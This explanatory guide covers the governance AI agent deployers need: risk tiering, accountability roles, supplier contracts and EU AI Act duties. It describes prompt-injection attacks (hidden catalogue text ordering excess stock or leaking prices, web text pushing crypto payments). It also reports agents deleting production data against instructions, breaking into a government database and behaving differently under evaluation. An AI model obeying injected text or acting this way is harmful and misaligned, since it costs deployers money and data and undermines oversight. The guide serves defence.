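# What organisations need in place before deploying AI agents and joining shared agent standards

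## What changes when an organisation lets an AI agent act?

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to plan and take actions over several steps towards a goal. A chatbot writes text for a person to read, whereas an agent can also change a customer record, send an email or place an order. Companies already use agents to write code, answer customers and handle routine office work. The organisation that uses an agent is its deployer, whether it built or bought the agent. A deployer has to decide beforehand what the agent may do, who is responsible for it and how to stop it. The deployer has more to decide if the agent will deal with other organisations' agents.

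A hypothetical wholesaler sells kitchen equipment to restaurants. Its AI purchasing agent reads suppliers' catalogues and the firm's stock records, drafts and places orders, and emails suppliers about prices and delivery dates. The wholesaler bought the agent from a software company, which built it on another company's language model. A purchasing manager tells the agent what to restock. The agent cannot pay invoices, which the finance staff still handle, but an order it places may already commit the wholesaler to buy.

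### What an agent consists of

There is no single agreed definition of an agent, but the parts are fairly standard. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) sets them out in its guide for deployers, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The central model turns instructions and incoming material into a plan and then into a next step. The instructions set the agent's role and limits in plain language, for example to restock only from approved suppliers. Memory holds information from earlier steps or sessions, such as which supplier delivered late. Tools are functions the agent can call to read from or change another system. The wholesaler's agent has tools for searching catalogues, checking stock, placing orders and sending email. Protocols are shared formats for connecting agents to tools, as in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), or to each other, as in the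 Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A).

The remaining core parts are controls, which limit what the agent can reach, block some actions and hold others for a person's approval, and logs, which record what the agent did. IMDA added both to its list only in May 2026, a change the law firm Baker McKenzie highlighted in *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). This matters to buyers because, on this view, a product with a model and tools but no access limits or usable logs is an unfinished agent.

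The model only produces text. When that text names a tool and the values to pass to it, the surrounding software runs the tool and, for example, places an order. Software can check or refuse the call before the tool runs, which is why many of the enforceable limits on agents apply at that point.

An agent's action space is the set of actions it can take, fixed by its tools and its permissions on them. Its autonomy is how far it can decide its own steps without a person's approval. The wholesaler expands its agent's action space by adding a tool for cancelling orders. If the manager stops signing off each order, the agent gains autonomy but its action space stays the same. Firms grade autonomy in levels, from approving every action to auditing actions afterwards. Action space can grow abruptly when an agent is given control of a computer and a browser, because it can then do almost anything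 a person at that computer could.

Among IMDA's risk factors, the scope of an agent's actions affects how bad a failure would be, while its autonomy affects how likely one is. A firm that checks only whether somebody approves the agent's work has not assessed how much damage one bad approval could do.

### Why rules for chatbots and ordinary software fall short

Workplace rules for chatbots typically tell staff to check an answer before they rely on it. That works because nothing happens until a person acts, but an agent can act on a false statement itself. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), a study of what companies fear from agents and need explained about them, found practitioners worried about this. They feared results ranging from leaked intellectual property to a deleted database, and one insisted on human validation before an agent changed machinery settings. Some mistakes can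 be corrected, such as a meeting booked for the wrong day, but an agent cannot take back an email that a supplier has read.

Rules for ordinary software depend on a program continuing to behave as it did in testing. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre and five allied agencies point out that identical prompts can lead an agent to different actions, because the model's output is partly random and the context around the prompt changes. They also warn that an agent can meet a goal as written while defeating its purpose. For example, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime might switch off security updates to avoid restarts.

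That example is hypothetical, but the law firm Crowell & Moring describes a real one in *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026). In spring 2026 the founder of a technology company disclosed that the company's agent had deleted production data, the live data the business ran on, while trying to fix a problem. The agent had instructions not to guess and not to run destructive commands. This is one founder's account of one failure, but it illustrates the difference between telling an agent not to do something and making it unable to do it.

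Firms can build on their existing rules. IMDA says the underlying risks are familiar, inherited from software and language models, and ASD's ACSC and its partners want organisations to manage agents within their existing cyber security frameworks. Firms need to rewrite only the rules that assume there is a person between an output and its effect, or that a program follows the same path every time.

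Errors also carry into later steps. IMDA gives the example of a supply chain agent that starts from a false inventory figure and then reorders far too much or too little. Suppose the wholesaler's agent reads a stock of 400 ovens as 40. It drafts an order for 360 more, places it, emails the supplier to ask for early delivery, and stores the low figure in memory for next week. Each later step is sensible given the wrong figure, so a reviewer who sees only the email is unlikely to catch the mistake. Agents can also work faster than people can watch them. When several agents share a task, one agent's wrong output becomes another's input, and if the second agent belongs to a supplier, the wholesaler may be unable to inspect it.

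### Prompt injection

An agent reads a lot of text that its deployer did not write. In a prompt injection, someone places text in this material to make the agent follow their instructions. A dishonest supplier, or an intruder on an honest supplier's website, could hide an instruction in a catalogue, in white letters on a white background, for any purchasing agent to triple its order or reply with rivals' prices. A human buyer would not see the instruction, but the agent's model would receive it with the rest of the page.

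The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) traces the weakness to the way language models work in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*. A model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far, and nothing in that process reliably separates the manager's instruction from the catalogue's contents. In SQL injection, an older attack, someone types a database command into a web form and a badly written program runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which ensure that the database never treats a visitor's input as a command. Language models have no equivalent, and the NCSC thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection. It advises focusing on limiting the consequences, as summarised in Security Boulevard's *Prompt Injection Can’t Be Fully Mitigated, NCSC Says Reduce Impact Instead* (2025).

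For the wholesaler, this means assuming that a hidden instruction will eventually get through, and working out what the agent could then order, send or reveal. Filters for suspicious text are worth having, but they will miss some of it, and the possible loss then depends on the actions available to the agent.

Attackers are already trying this on the open web. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Attackers can also use email. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe a phishing message whose text causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware. The wholesaler's agent reads both web pages and email.

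### Kinds of harm, and the parties involved

IMDA sorts the harm that agents do into five kinds. The right-hand column applies them to the wholesaler.

| Kind of harm | What happens | In the wholesaler's case |
|---|---|---|
| Erroneous action | The agent does the wrong thing | It orders 360 ovens that nobody needs |
| Unauthorised action | The agent acts outside its permitted scope | It places an order that company policy reserves for a manager |
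| Biased or unfair action | The agent's choices treat some people or firms unfairly | It keeps passing over small suppliers that offer the same terms |
| Data breach | The agent exposes sensitive data or wrongly alters it | It emails one supplier's confidential prices to another |
| Disruption of connected systems | The agent damages or overloads a system it can reach | It floods a supplier's ordering site with requests |

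One cause can produce several of these kinds of outcome. The six agencies describe a hypothetical case similar to the wholesaler's. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at the start. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, which nobody had considered risky, and gains the agent's access through it. The attacker alters contracts and approves payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent made every change. In IMDA's terms, this is both an unauthorised action and a data breach.

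Several parties could have prevented it. IMDA's chain starts with the model developer, who trains the language model. Platform providers supply the environment where others build and run agents, and tooling providers supply the tools and connections. A system provider, or app developer, assembles these into a working agent. The deployer puts the agent to work, and the end user gives it tasks or relies on its results. One organisation can hold several of these roles. If the wholesaler had built its own agent, it would be both system provider and deployer. Here, the software company is the system provider, the wholesaler is the deployer and the purchasing manager is an end user. The suppliers are not in the chain, although they write much of what the agent reads and receive the orders it places.

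### Where the guidance comes from

In 2023, OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, set out seven practices, including human approval of actions, automatic monitoring and a way to interrupt the agent. Governments took up the subject in earnest in 2026. On 22 January, Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) announced the first version of IMDA's framework at the World Economic Forum in Davos (*Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). In February, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology began an initiative on agent standards. The six agencies published their joint guidance on 1 May, and China issued a policy on agents a week later. IMDA released version 1.5 of its framework on 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 companies.

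Of these, the IMDA framework and the joint guidance are the most complete for a deployer, and both are voluntary. When a member of Singapore's parliament asked what would turn the framework from a "voluntary code" into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors, MDDI (2026) replied that the framework "sets out guidance" but did not say what would. Firms that ignore it are still subject to other rules. In October, a minister told parliament that existing regulations cover agents and that the government was reviewing how to strengthen its frameworks (Tan, 2026, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*). Members had raised the issue after an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian national healthcare database, the first known case of AI hacking a government network. A week after the minister's statement, Singapore released a starter kit for testing agents.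 *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) links the release to reports of agents acting in unintended ways. In November, the government was still working with industry and other countries on safeguards and standards (AsiaOne, 2026, *'Who answers for AI agents?'*).

The joint guidance comes from the Australian centre, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency in the United States, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. In its release notice, CISA (2026) presents the contents as recommendations, and readers are told in a disclaimer not to treat them as legal advice. The agencies are stricter than IMDA. They recommend that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, while IMDA allows riskier ones if people approve the important steps.

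Neither document measures whether its advice works. The joint guidance relies largely on invented scenarios. IMDA includes real cases from companies and government agencies, but each describes what one organisation did, with no comparison group. Dayos, an automation company, replaced its IT ticketing software with an agent and reports saving $121,000 a year in licence costs. That figure doesn't show whether the agent resolves tickets better or worse than the old system, or how much the safeguards around it contributed. IMDA also asks contributors for examples of responsible deployment, so a firm whose agent failed has little reason to submit its case.

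## Which tasks should an agent be given, and with how much autonomy?

Some tasks don't need an agent. IMDA tells deployers to weigh the risks of each use against its benefits, and points out that software that follows the same steps every time is better for some tasks. ASD's ACSC and its partners add that organisations could cut back or drop a low-value repetitive process instead of automating it.

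Suppose the wholesaler reorders cleaning fluid whenever stock falls below 50 bottles. A one-line rule can do that and will work the same way every time. Catalogues are harder to process because each supplier uses its own layout and changes it without notice. Fixed rules can't cover them all, so a language model is useful there. If no buyer opens the weekly price summary, the wholesaler should stop producing it instead of giving the task to an agent.

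A firm can also combine fixed rules with some freedom for the agent, as IMDA notes most business agents already do. The wholesaler's agent could extract prices from a catalogue and pass them to ordinary software that calculates how much to order, which leaves fewer steps for the model to get wrong. In Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026), Calvin Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, calls it a "really bad idea" for software to carry out plans that a language model wrote, because the model's output is unpredictable. That is a good argument for fixed software wherever a firm knows the steps in advance, but it would also rule out the open-ended work that firms buy agents for.

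### What makes a task risky

IMDA lists five factors that affect a failure's impact, or how bad it would be, and five that affect its likelihood.

| Factor | What raises the risk | The wholesaler's agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Impact** | | |
| Domain | Errors are costly, or important processes depend on the agent | Wrong orders cost money, but nobody gets hurt |
| Sensitive data | The agent sees personal or confidential data, or keeps it in memory | It reads suppliers' confidential prices |
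| External access | It can leak data to outside systems or overload them | It emails suppliers and uses their ordering sites |
| Scope of actions | It can change data as well as read it, or has many actions to choose from | It places orders but cannot pay invoices |
| Reversibility | Its actions are hard to undo | A supplier may refuse to cancel an order |
| **Likelihood** | | |
| Autonomy | It plans its own steps instead of following a procedure | It works out how to fill the manager's restocking list |
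| Task complexity | The task has many steps or needs fine judgement | It compares delivery terms as well as prices |
| Exposure | It reads material that outsiders control | It reads catalogues and suppliers' emails |
| Outside provider | The deployer cannot see or control how it works | The wholesaler bought it from a software company |
| System complexity | Several agents interact or act on each other's results | It works alone for now |

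External access appears under both headings because data can leak out through the connection, which makes a failure worse, and hidden instructions can come in, which makes a failure more likely. An agent that only reads web pages therefore has little impact by itself but is highly exposed to hidden instructions.

Whether an action can be undone can depend on the law as much as on the software. The wholesaler can delete an order from its own records in a second, but if the supplier has accepted the order, there may still be a contract.

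IMDA gives no weights or cut-off scores, so two firms could use the same list and reach different answers. The list is more useful for finding what to change. The wholesaler can't do much about its domain, but it can take away a tool or make the agent follow a set procedure, then score the task again. IMDA says some risk will always remain, and that the organisation has to decide whether it can accept that risk. For attacks, IMDA recommends tracing how untrusted material could move through the system, for example from a catalogue into the agent's memory and then into next week's order.

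### How three companies graded their agents

IMDA's most detailed example is Dayos, a company that replaced its IT ticketing software with an agent. Before launch, Dayos scored every type of ticket on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It then used the scores to sort the tickets into three tiers.

Tier 1 contains 60% of tickets, such as password resets, access requests and status enquiries. The agent proposes a fix and the employee who raised the ticket confirms it or objects; no engineer is involved. Every two weeks a reviewer checks a sample of the agent's actions and recorded reasoning. Tier 2 contains 30%, including failed connections between systems and updates to the chart of accounts (the list of categories in a firm's bookkeeping). The agent investigates and suggests a fix, but an engineer must approve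 it before anything runs. The agent takes no part in Tier 3, the remaining 10%, which consists of software releases to live systems, security changes and changes to permissions.

Dayos's three questions don't cover how likely the agent is to make a mistake. A task the agent often gets wrong could therefore stay in Tier 1, as long as each error looked small and easy to undo. Undoing an error also depends on noticing it in time. If the agent gives the wrong person access to a folder, Dayos can withdraw the access, but if nobody notices for two weeks, that person may already have read everything in the folder.

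Tier 1 tickets make up 60% of all tickets, but the agent may resolve a smaller share on its own. In a June press release, Dayos (2026) reported that the agent resolves 60% of Tier 1 tickets autonomously. If both figures are right, the agent closes about 36% of all tickets without an engineer.

MSD, a drug company with 75,000 employees, grades whole agents instead of tasks. According to IMDA, the company uses five levels of agency, based on factors such as what an agent can do, what data it uses and how closely people oversee it. Agents at the lower levels get a quick, light review. Those at the middle levels go through the company's existing AI impact assessment. Agents at higher levels also get a review of how they fit into the company's IT systems, with testing where appropriate. MSD is still building software to check agents' actions against its policies while the agents run, and won't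 enable the higher levels until the software is in place.

With several approval routes, a team that wants an agent to summarise meetings does not have to wait behind a team that wants one to edit clinical documents. But a single grade can suit an agent poorly. The wholesaler's agent spends most of its time reading catalogues, but its power to place orders would probably determine its grade. Grading each task avoids this, although someone then has to keep the list of tasks complete. The wholesaler could do both, using the agent's overall grade to decide who must approve it and the task grades to decide what it may do alone.

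OCBC, a Singaporean bank, uses agents on a sensitive task but gives them very little authority. The agents draft memos for its subsidiary Bank of Singapore on where private banking clients' wealth came from, using tax filings, company reports, property documents and dividend statements. Each agent has one narrow job, such as extracting figures or checking a draft, and starts only when a set workflow triggers it. Staff check the agents' work on the financial documents partway through and approve the final memo. The agents cannot accept a client or make a credit or risk decision.

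OCBC's agents make no formal decisions, but their drafts can still influence the people who sign them. In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), the technology executive Tony Bader describes people who approve a choice after software has ranked the options and filtered the evidence, such as a procurement director looking at a ranked list of suppliers. If OCBC's agents left an odd payment out of a draft memo, a reviewer who read only the memo would not know to ask about it. The check partway through should help, because staff look at the evidence before they see the finished memo. IMDA does not report how often reviewers correct the drafts, which would show whether they do more than sign them.

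### The purchasing agent's tasks

The wholesaler could sort its own agent's work into the tiers that Dayos used.

| Task | Tier | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Read a catalogue | 1 | Act alone, with spot checks afterwards |
| Draft an order | 1 | Act alone, since a draft commits nobody |
| Place a small order | 2 | Prepare the order and wait for the manager's approval |
| Change a supplier's bank details | 3 | Nothing; finance staff make the change |

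Reading a catalogue changes nothing, so a mistake does no harm until somebody acts on it. But this task is also the one most likely to expose the agent to a prompt injection. The wholesaler can keep it in Tier 1 only if text in a catalogue cannot trigger a riskier action without a further check.

The wholesaler can delete a bad draft, so drafting belongs in Tier 1 too. However, the manager could approve a draft without noticing the mistake behind it, such as the misread oven stock. The draft should show the stock figure the agent used and its source, so the manager can check it.

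A small order might be one under $500 from an approved supplier. It belongs in Tier 2 because the possible loss is limited but the order may be binding. Once the manager has had almost nothing to correct for some months, the wholesaler could let the agent place these orders alone, with a weekly limit on the total.

The purchasing agent should have no tool for changing suppliers' bank details, which are a familiar target for fraud. A thief poses as a supplier and asks the customer to pay future invoices into a new account. The agent reads suppliers' emails all day, so it would receive such requests, and money paid to a thief is hard to recover. Suppliers rarely change banks, so automating these changes would save very little time.

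### Should agents do only low-risk work?

ASD's ACSC and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this advice excludes OCBC's memos, because they draw on clients' tax records, and probably the wholesaler's agent, because it has access to confidential prices.

The agencies' main reason is that nobody can yet verify an agent's behaviour well enough in advance. Existing tests only partly reproduce real conditions, and small changes in wording can alter their results. Some agents may also behave differently during an evaluation, and agents can combine tools in ways that nobody foresaw. Until tests and standards improve, the agencies want organisations to assume that agents may misbehave, and to prioritise containing and reversing the damage over efficiency. Their readers include operators of critical infrastructure, for whom one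 serious failure could outweigh years of saved labour.

IMDA agrees that agents are unpredictable, but says the deployer can reduce a task's risk by restricting the agent's access, fixing its procedure or requiring approval. A ban on sensitive tasks would exclude OCBC's agents even though they cannot act on what they read. IMDA does advise against some uses, such as running OpenClaw, an open-source agent that launched with few security controls, in its standard form on systems that handle sensitive data or financial transactions.

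The agencies and IMDA agree more than their headline advice suggests. The agencies recommend giving agents more access and autonomy in phases, and IMDA also recommends a gradual rollout. The agencies also describe safeguards for high-impact actions, including a person's approval, which would hardly be needed if agents always stayed with low-risk work. Their restriction to low-risk work is therefore probably best read as temporary. The two sides still disagree about what a firm must know before it gives an agent riskier work. The agencies want better evidence that agents in general are safe, whereas IMDA lets a firm go ahead once it judges that the remaining risk of its own agent is tolerable.

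*Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on an August survey by VentureBeat, a technology news site, that gives some support to the agencies' doubts about testing. Among respondents whose organisations test AI before release, 61% said that in the past year at least one agent or language-model feature had passed the tests and then caused a failure that customers saw. The survey doesn't show how serious those failures were, or how many features passed and then worked well.

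For the wholesaler, the right approach depends on what the agent can do with sensitive data. If the agent reads confidential prices but can write only to the purchasing manager, the risk is fairly small and IMDA's approach seems reasonable. If it can also email rival suppliers, one hidden instruction could make it reveal those prices, and the agencies' caution looks right.

### What firms allow in practice

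Many firms are as cautious as the agencies, particularly in the wholesaler's own industry. PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) draws on a May survey of 60 technology executives at US companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue. Every wholesale firm limited its agents to looking things up, as did 90% of retailers and 85% of construction firms. Only retailers let agents carry out any actions, and 5% of them did so, with a person's approval. An agent that places orders would therefore go further than any wholesaler in the survey allowed. The sample is small and contains only very large firms. Although the wholesalers restricted their agents, they used AI for 35 of the 75 tasks the survey tracked.

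Agents had much more authority in a survey of 1,754 business and government leaders by the consultancy EY and Oxford Economics, reported in EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026). Of these leaders, 41% said their organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions, but only 6% could monitor, detect and recover from problems across most or all of their agents. The surveys differed in their respondents and questions, and respondents may not agree on what counts as a material decision. Even so, the EY results suggest that many organisations gave agents authority before having the controls that either IMDA or the agencies recommend.

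Some firms have become more careful. In VentureBeat's July survey, 75% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents said they already let some changes to live systems go ahead on automated checks alone, or planned to within a year. Plumb reports that this share fell to 56% in August, when 32% already allowed it for specific low-risk agents or changes. The share expecting to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%. The two surveys drew separate groups of volunteers from VentureBeat's readers and panel members, so the size of the shift is uncertain.

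Caution can also lead firms to use agents where they are least needed. Business Standard cites a survey of 500 companies by the IT firm Infosys and HfS Research, in which almost 60% said their most advanced agents were doing simple, rules-based tasks, which ordinary software often does more predictably. A firm may reasonably start with such tasks to learn how its agents behave, but it should compare the results with those of ordinary software before concluding that the agent was worth buying.

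### Where tiering can fail

Tiers grade each action separately, but several harmless actions can add up to a harmful one. If the wholesaler lets its agent place orders under $500 without approval and sets no limit on the total, the agent could place 40 orders of $490 in a day, spending $19,600 without breaking a rule. The agent could also cause a data breach through three steps that might each be in Tier 1: reading one supplier's confidential price, saving it to memory, and later mentioning it in a routine email to another supplier.

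ASD's ACSC and its partners warn about such chains of actions, and want agents approved for low-risk tasks to be unable to move on to riskier ones by themselves. The wholesaler therefore has to grade whole workflows as well as single actions. It can limit totals and use software to apply rules to sequences of actions, such as blocking emails to outsiders after the agent has opened a confidential price list.

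Scores also depend on who does the scoring. Dayos scored its own tickets, and it sells the platform its agent runs on. In a May press release, Dayos (2026) used the case to promote that platform, which starts at $60,000 a year. The scores may well be sound, but the company had a commercial reason to find that its agent could safely handle a lot of work. The boundary between access requests (Tier 1) and permission changes (Tier 3) looks especially open to argument, because granting someone access usually means changing a permission. IMDA's account doesn't explain how Dayos tells the two apart.

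In a firm with approval routes like MSD's, a team that wants its agent approved quickly has a reason to give it a low grade. A second person from outside the team should score the agent separately, and the two should discuss any large difference. Written examples for each tier would also help, especially examples of cases near the boundary between tiers.

The agent may do part of the sorting. Dayos's staff decided which types of ticket belong in each tier, but the agent reads each new ticket, judges how urgent and complex it is, and resolves it or sends it to a person. ASD's ACSC and its partners say designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when a person's approval is necessary. An employee, or an intruder posing as one, could mislead the agent by describing a permission change as a simple access request. Dayos says its controls block unauthorised tool calls whatever the agent's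 reasoning. If those controls cover every Tier 3 action, they will block the agent when it tries to carry out a Tier 3 ticket it has sorted into a lower tier. They would not catch a Tier 2 ticket sorted into Tier 1 if the agent uses the same tools for both.

A score can also go out of date. In the agencies' procurement scenario, the organisation checked the agent's permissions only at the start. The wholesaler should score its agent again whenever it adds a tool, raises a spending limit or moves to a new model. For example, a tool for cancelling orders makes the agent's own mistakes easier to undo, but it also lets someone who hijacks the agent cancel orders for stock that the firm needs.

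## Who is responsible for what an agent does?

When the wholesaler gives its purchasing agent a new tool, somebody has to score the agent's tasks again, and somebody needs the power to take the tool away. The firm should name those people before launch, because the agent cannot answer for itself. Unlike an employee, an agent that orders the wrong ovens has no job or reputation to lose. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone, 2026) argues that background checks and progressive discipline work poorly for agents because both assume a person who persists over time and bears responsibility for choices. IMDA holds that the organisation that deploys an agent, and the people who oversee it, remain accountable for what it does.

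### Roles inside the firm

IMDA divides responsibility for agents among four groups: leaders, product teams, cyber security teams and users. It leaves out internal auditors and doesn't settle who can overrule whom, which becomes a problem when a product team wants to launch an agent and a security specialist objects. The table below builds on the duties IMDA assigns, adds the missing roles and includes a suggested veto for every role except internal audit.

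| Role | What it decides | What it may veto |
|---|---|---|
| Board or executives | The firm's goals for agents, the uses it permits, the data agents may see, and how staff escalate problems | Any agent or use |
| Agent owner | Whether the agent suits its task, what it may do and who oversees it | Any new tool, permission or task for that agent |
| Product team | How to design, test, release and monitor the agent | A release that fails its tests |
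| Security | The minimum protections, and how to test them against attack | A launch or connection without those protections |
| Risk and compliance | Which laws and company rules apply, and what assessment they require | A use that breaks them |
| Internal audit | What to inspect, and when | Nothing; it reports problems to the board |
| Users | Whether to accept, correct or reject the agent's work | Any output or action they review |

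Internal audit has no veto because auditors who approved a launch would later be checking their own decision. The organisation needs a way to settle disagreements over the other vetoes. If security blocks the purchasing agent and its owner thinks the objection is excessive, an executive should decide and sign a written explanation.

The agent owner is the named person who answers for one agent inside the organisation. The owner should be one person because each member of a committee can assume that another is watching. The owner has to be senior enough to stop the agent and close enough to the work to notice when something is wrong. At the wholesaler, the operations director could own the purchasing agent while the purchasing manager approves its orders. If the manager did both jobs, he would be judging whether his own approvals were careful. The owner also needs a deputy for holidays, and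 the firm has to update its agent register, the central list of its agents, when an owner leaves.

A small firm cannot fill seven separate roles. The wholesaler's IT manager might handle both the product and the security work, and the managing director might cover compliance. The firm should still keep auditing separate, perhaps by paying an outside accountant to inspect the agent's records once a year.

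Assigning the roles on paper does not prove that anyone performs them. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns firms against relying on an organisation chart. The IAPP would look for a named reviewer, the decisions that person can make, the event that triggers an intervention, the escalation route and a record of what happened. For the wholesaler, the trigger might be an order three times the usual size, which the operations director must investigate before the supplier ships it.

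### How PwC Singapore divides the work

IMDA describes how PwC Singapore, a professional services firm, allocated responsibility for three agents that draft research and analysis sections of internal reports. A user chooses the sections, and the agents find source material, combine it and write a draft from PwC's templates. Four parties share the responsibility:

- The **use case owner** confirms that the system meets a real business need, suits its purpose and fits PwC's AI governance rules. The owner stays accountable for its responsible use and for making sure that people oversee it.
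- The **Technology Risk Management Team** helps to assess technology, security and compliance risks. It advises on controls over models, tools, access rights and data sources.
- The **AI Factory**, the in-house team that built the system, writes the prompts, selects the model, and sets up the tools and guardrails. It also watches for changes to the model and manages updates, so that users don't have to.
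- The **end users and subject specialists** treat each output as a first draft. They check its accuracy, its completeness and whether it follows PwC's methods before anyone relies on it.

The separation between the use case owner and the AI Factory is the most useful part to copy, because it means the people who built the system do not decide alone whether the firm should use it. The risk team's role is weaker, since IMDA describes it as supporting and advising and mentions no power to block a launch. Advice may be enough for drafts that a specialist will rewrite, but the wholesaler's agent can commit the firm's money, so the wholesaler's security staff need a veto.

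PwC's arrangement also depends heavily on the final reviewers. IMDA gives no figures for the errors they catch or miss, so its account of how the firm divided the work doesn't show how well the arrangement performs.

### What supplier contracts should settle

PwC's AI Factory can manage model updates because it built the system. The wholesaler bought its agent, so it needs a contract to get much of the same control. IMDA tells deployers to clarify each party's obligations, particularly on security, performance and data protection. Access to logs and notice of changes should have their own clauses.

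| Subject | What the contract should settle | An example for the wholesaler |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Who fixes flaws, how soon the supplier reports a break-in, and which access controls it provides | The software company reports a break-in within 24 hours |
| Performance | A measurable standard, and what happens if the agent misses it | The agent extracts 99% of prices correctly from a sample of real catalogues |
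| Data use | What the supplier stores, for how long, and whether anyone may train models on it | Nobody trains a model on confidential prices |
| Logs | Which tool calls and access records the deployer can see and keep | The wholesaler can download every order and email, with the tool call behind it |
| Changes | How much notice the supplier gives of new models, tools or instructions | The wholesaler has 30 days to test a new model before the switch |

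For security, IMDA suggests asking for a separate identity for each agent and for keys that give access only to specified functions. It also warns that a deployer may struggle to learn what information an outside agent uses, what it infers from conversations and how the supplier stores this data.

The wholesaler has a contract with the software company but none with the developer of the underlying language model. The software company therefore has to obtain matching promises from its suppliers. If the model developer gives only two weeks' notice of a change, the software company cannot honestly promise the wholesaler 30 days' notice unless it can keep the old model running.

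A large supplier may refuse. The options IMDA lists are then to find another product, build one in-house or narrow the agent's job, for example by keeping sensitive data away from it. The wholesaler could withhold confidential price lists and let the agent draft orders without placing them. Its own ordering system and mail server can log each order and email even if the supplier shares nothing, although those logs won't show what led the agent to act. If the supplier won't announce changes, the wholesaler can run the same few catalogues through the agent every week and check whether the results change.

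A signed contract also gives only limited protection, because software suppliers commonly cap what they will pay, and payment cannot make a leaked price confidential again. If a contract has gaps, IMDA wants the deployer to reconsider whether it can accept the remaining risk.

### Can a firm blame its software?

A supplier contract settles whether the wholesaler or the software company bears a loss. An outsider who loses money because of the agent can still bring a claim against the wholesaler, and a small Canadian case suggests that blaming the software may be a poor defence.

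In the Civil Resolution Tribunal case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), passenger Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after a grandmother's death. According to the chatbot, travellers could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied in time, but Air Canada refused the claim. Its actual policy, on a page linked from the chatbot's answer, ruled out claims after travel.

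Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. Customers, he held, had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He found that the airline had failed to take reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

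The ruling is narrow. It comes from a small-claims tribunal and, as Business Law Today points out, is not a court decision. It also rests on negligence, so it does not make firms liable for every mistake their software makes. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked and did not submit the contract terms it wanted to rely on. A firm with good records of its testing might have had a better defence.

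The chatbot also gave only information, whereas the purchasing agent places orders. *Moffatt* does not settle whether the wholesaler must pay for 360 ovens that its agent ordered by mistake. That would depend on contract law, and perhaps on whether the supplier should have noticed the error. But the wholesaler gave the agent the means to place orders, so it would be unwise to rely on arguing that the agent acted alone.

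### Deployers' duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives deployers duties of their own, though most apply only to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 26* lists them in full. Deployers of high-risk systems must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. They must keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think that normal use may create a risk the Act covers, they must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using the system. Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

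These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Article 26 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that fall under EU safety laws. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated 21 October 2026) confirms both dates and attributes the delay partly to late technical standards.

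The rules cover systems already in use before those dates only if their design later changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Agents often receive new models and tools, so whether the rules cover an older agent will often depend on what counts as a significant change.

Buying kitchen equipment is not on the Annex III list, so the purchasing agent would fall outside Article 26 even if the wholesaler operated in the EU. Article 26 would apply to an agent that shortlisted job applicants, and if the wholesaler converted its purchasing agent to that work, it could take on the heavier duties of a provider. The original provider would then have to supply documentation, details of known failure modes and technical access for testing, unless it had clearly prohibited turning its product into a high-risk system. The wholesaler should therefore check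 for such a clause before putting an agent to a new use.

The Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have written agreements with the companies that supply its models and tools, setting out what information, access and help they will give it. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, which reproduces the amended text, shows that the Act provides for free, voluntary template contract terms. A deployer could draw on these even where the law does not require an agreement.

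Every deployer in the EU must already take measures to support its staff's AI literacy, even if its agents are low-risk. The amended text does not require deployers to guarantee any particular level of literacy.

Recent US state laws on frontier AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, instead place their duties on large developers of the most advanced models (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). They do not bind a wholesaler that only buys an agent built on one of these models, although ordinary contract, negligence and consumer protection law still does.

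### Data protection regulators on agents

Data protection law already applies wherever an agent handles information about people. Even the purchasing agent reads the names, phone numbers and emails of suppliers' sales staff. In European law, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data is the controller, and an organisation that handles the data on the controller's behalf is a processor.

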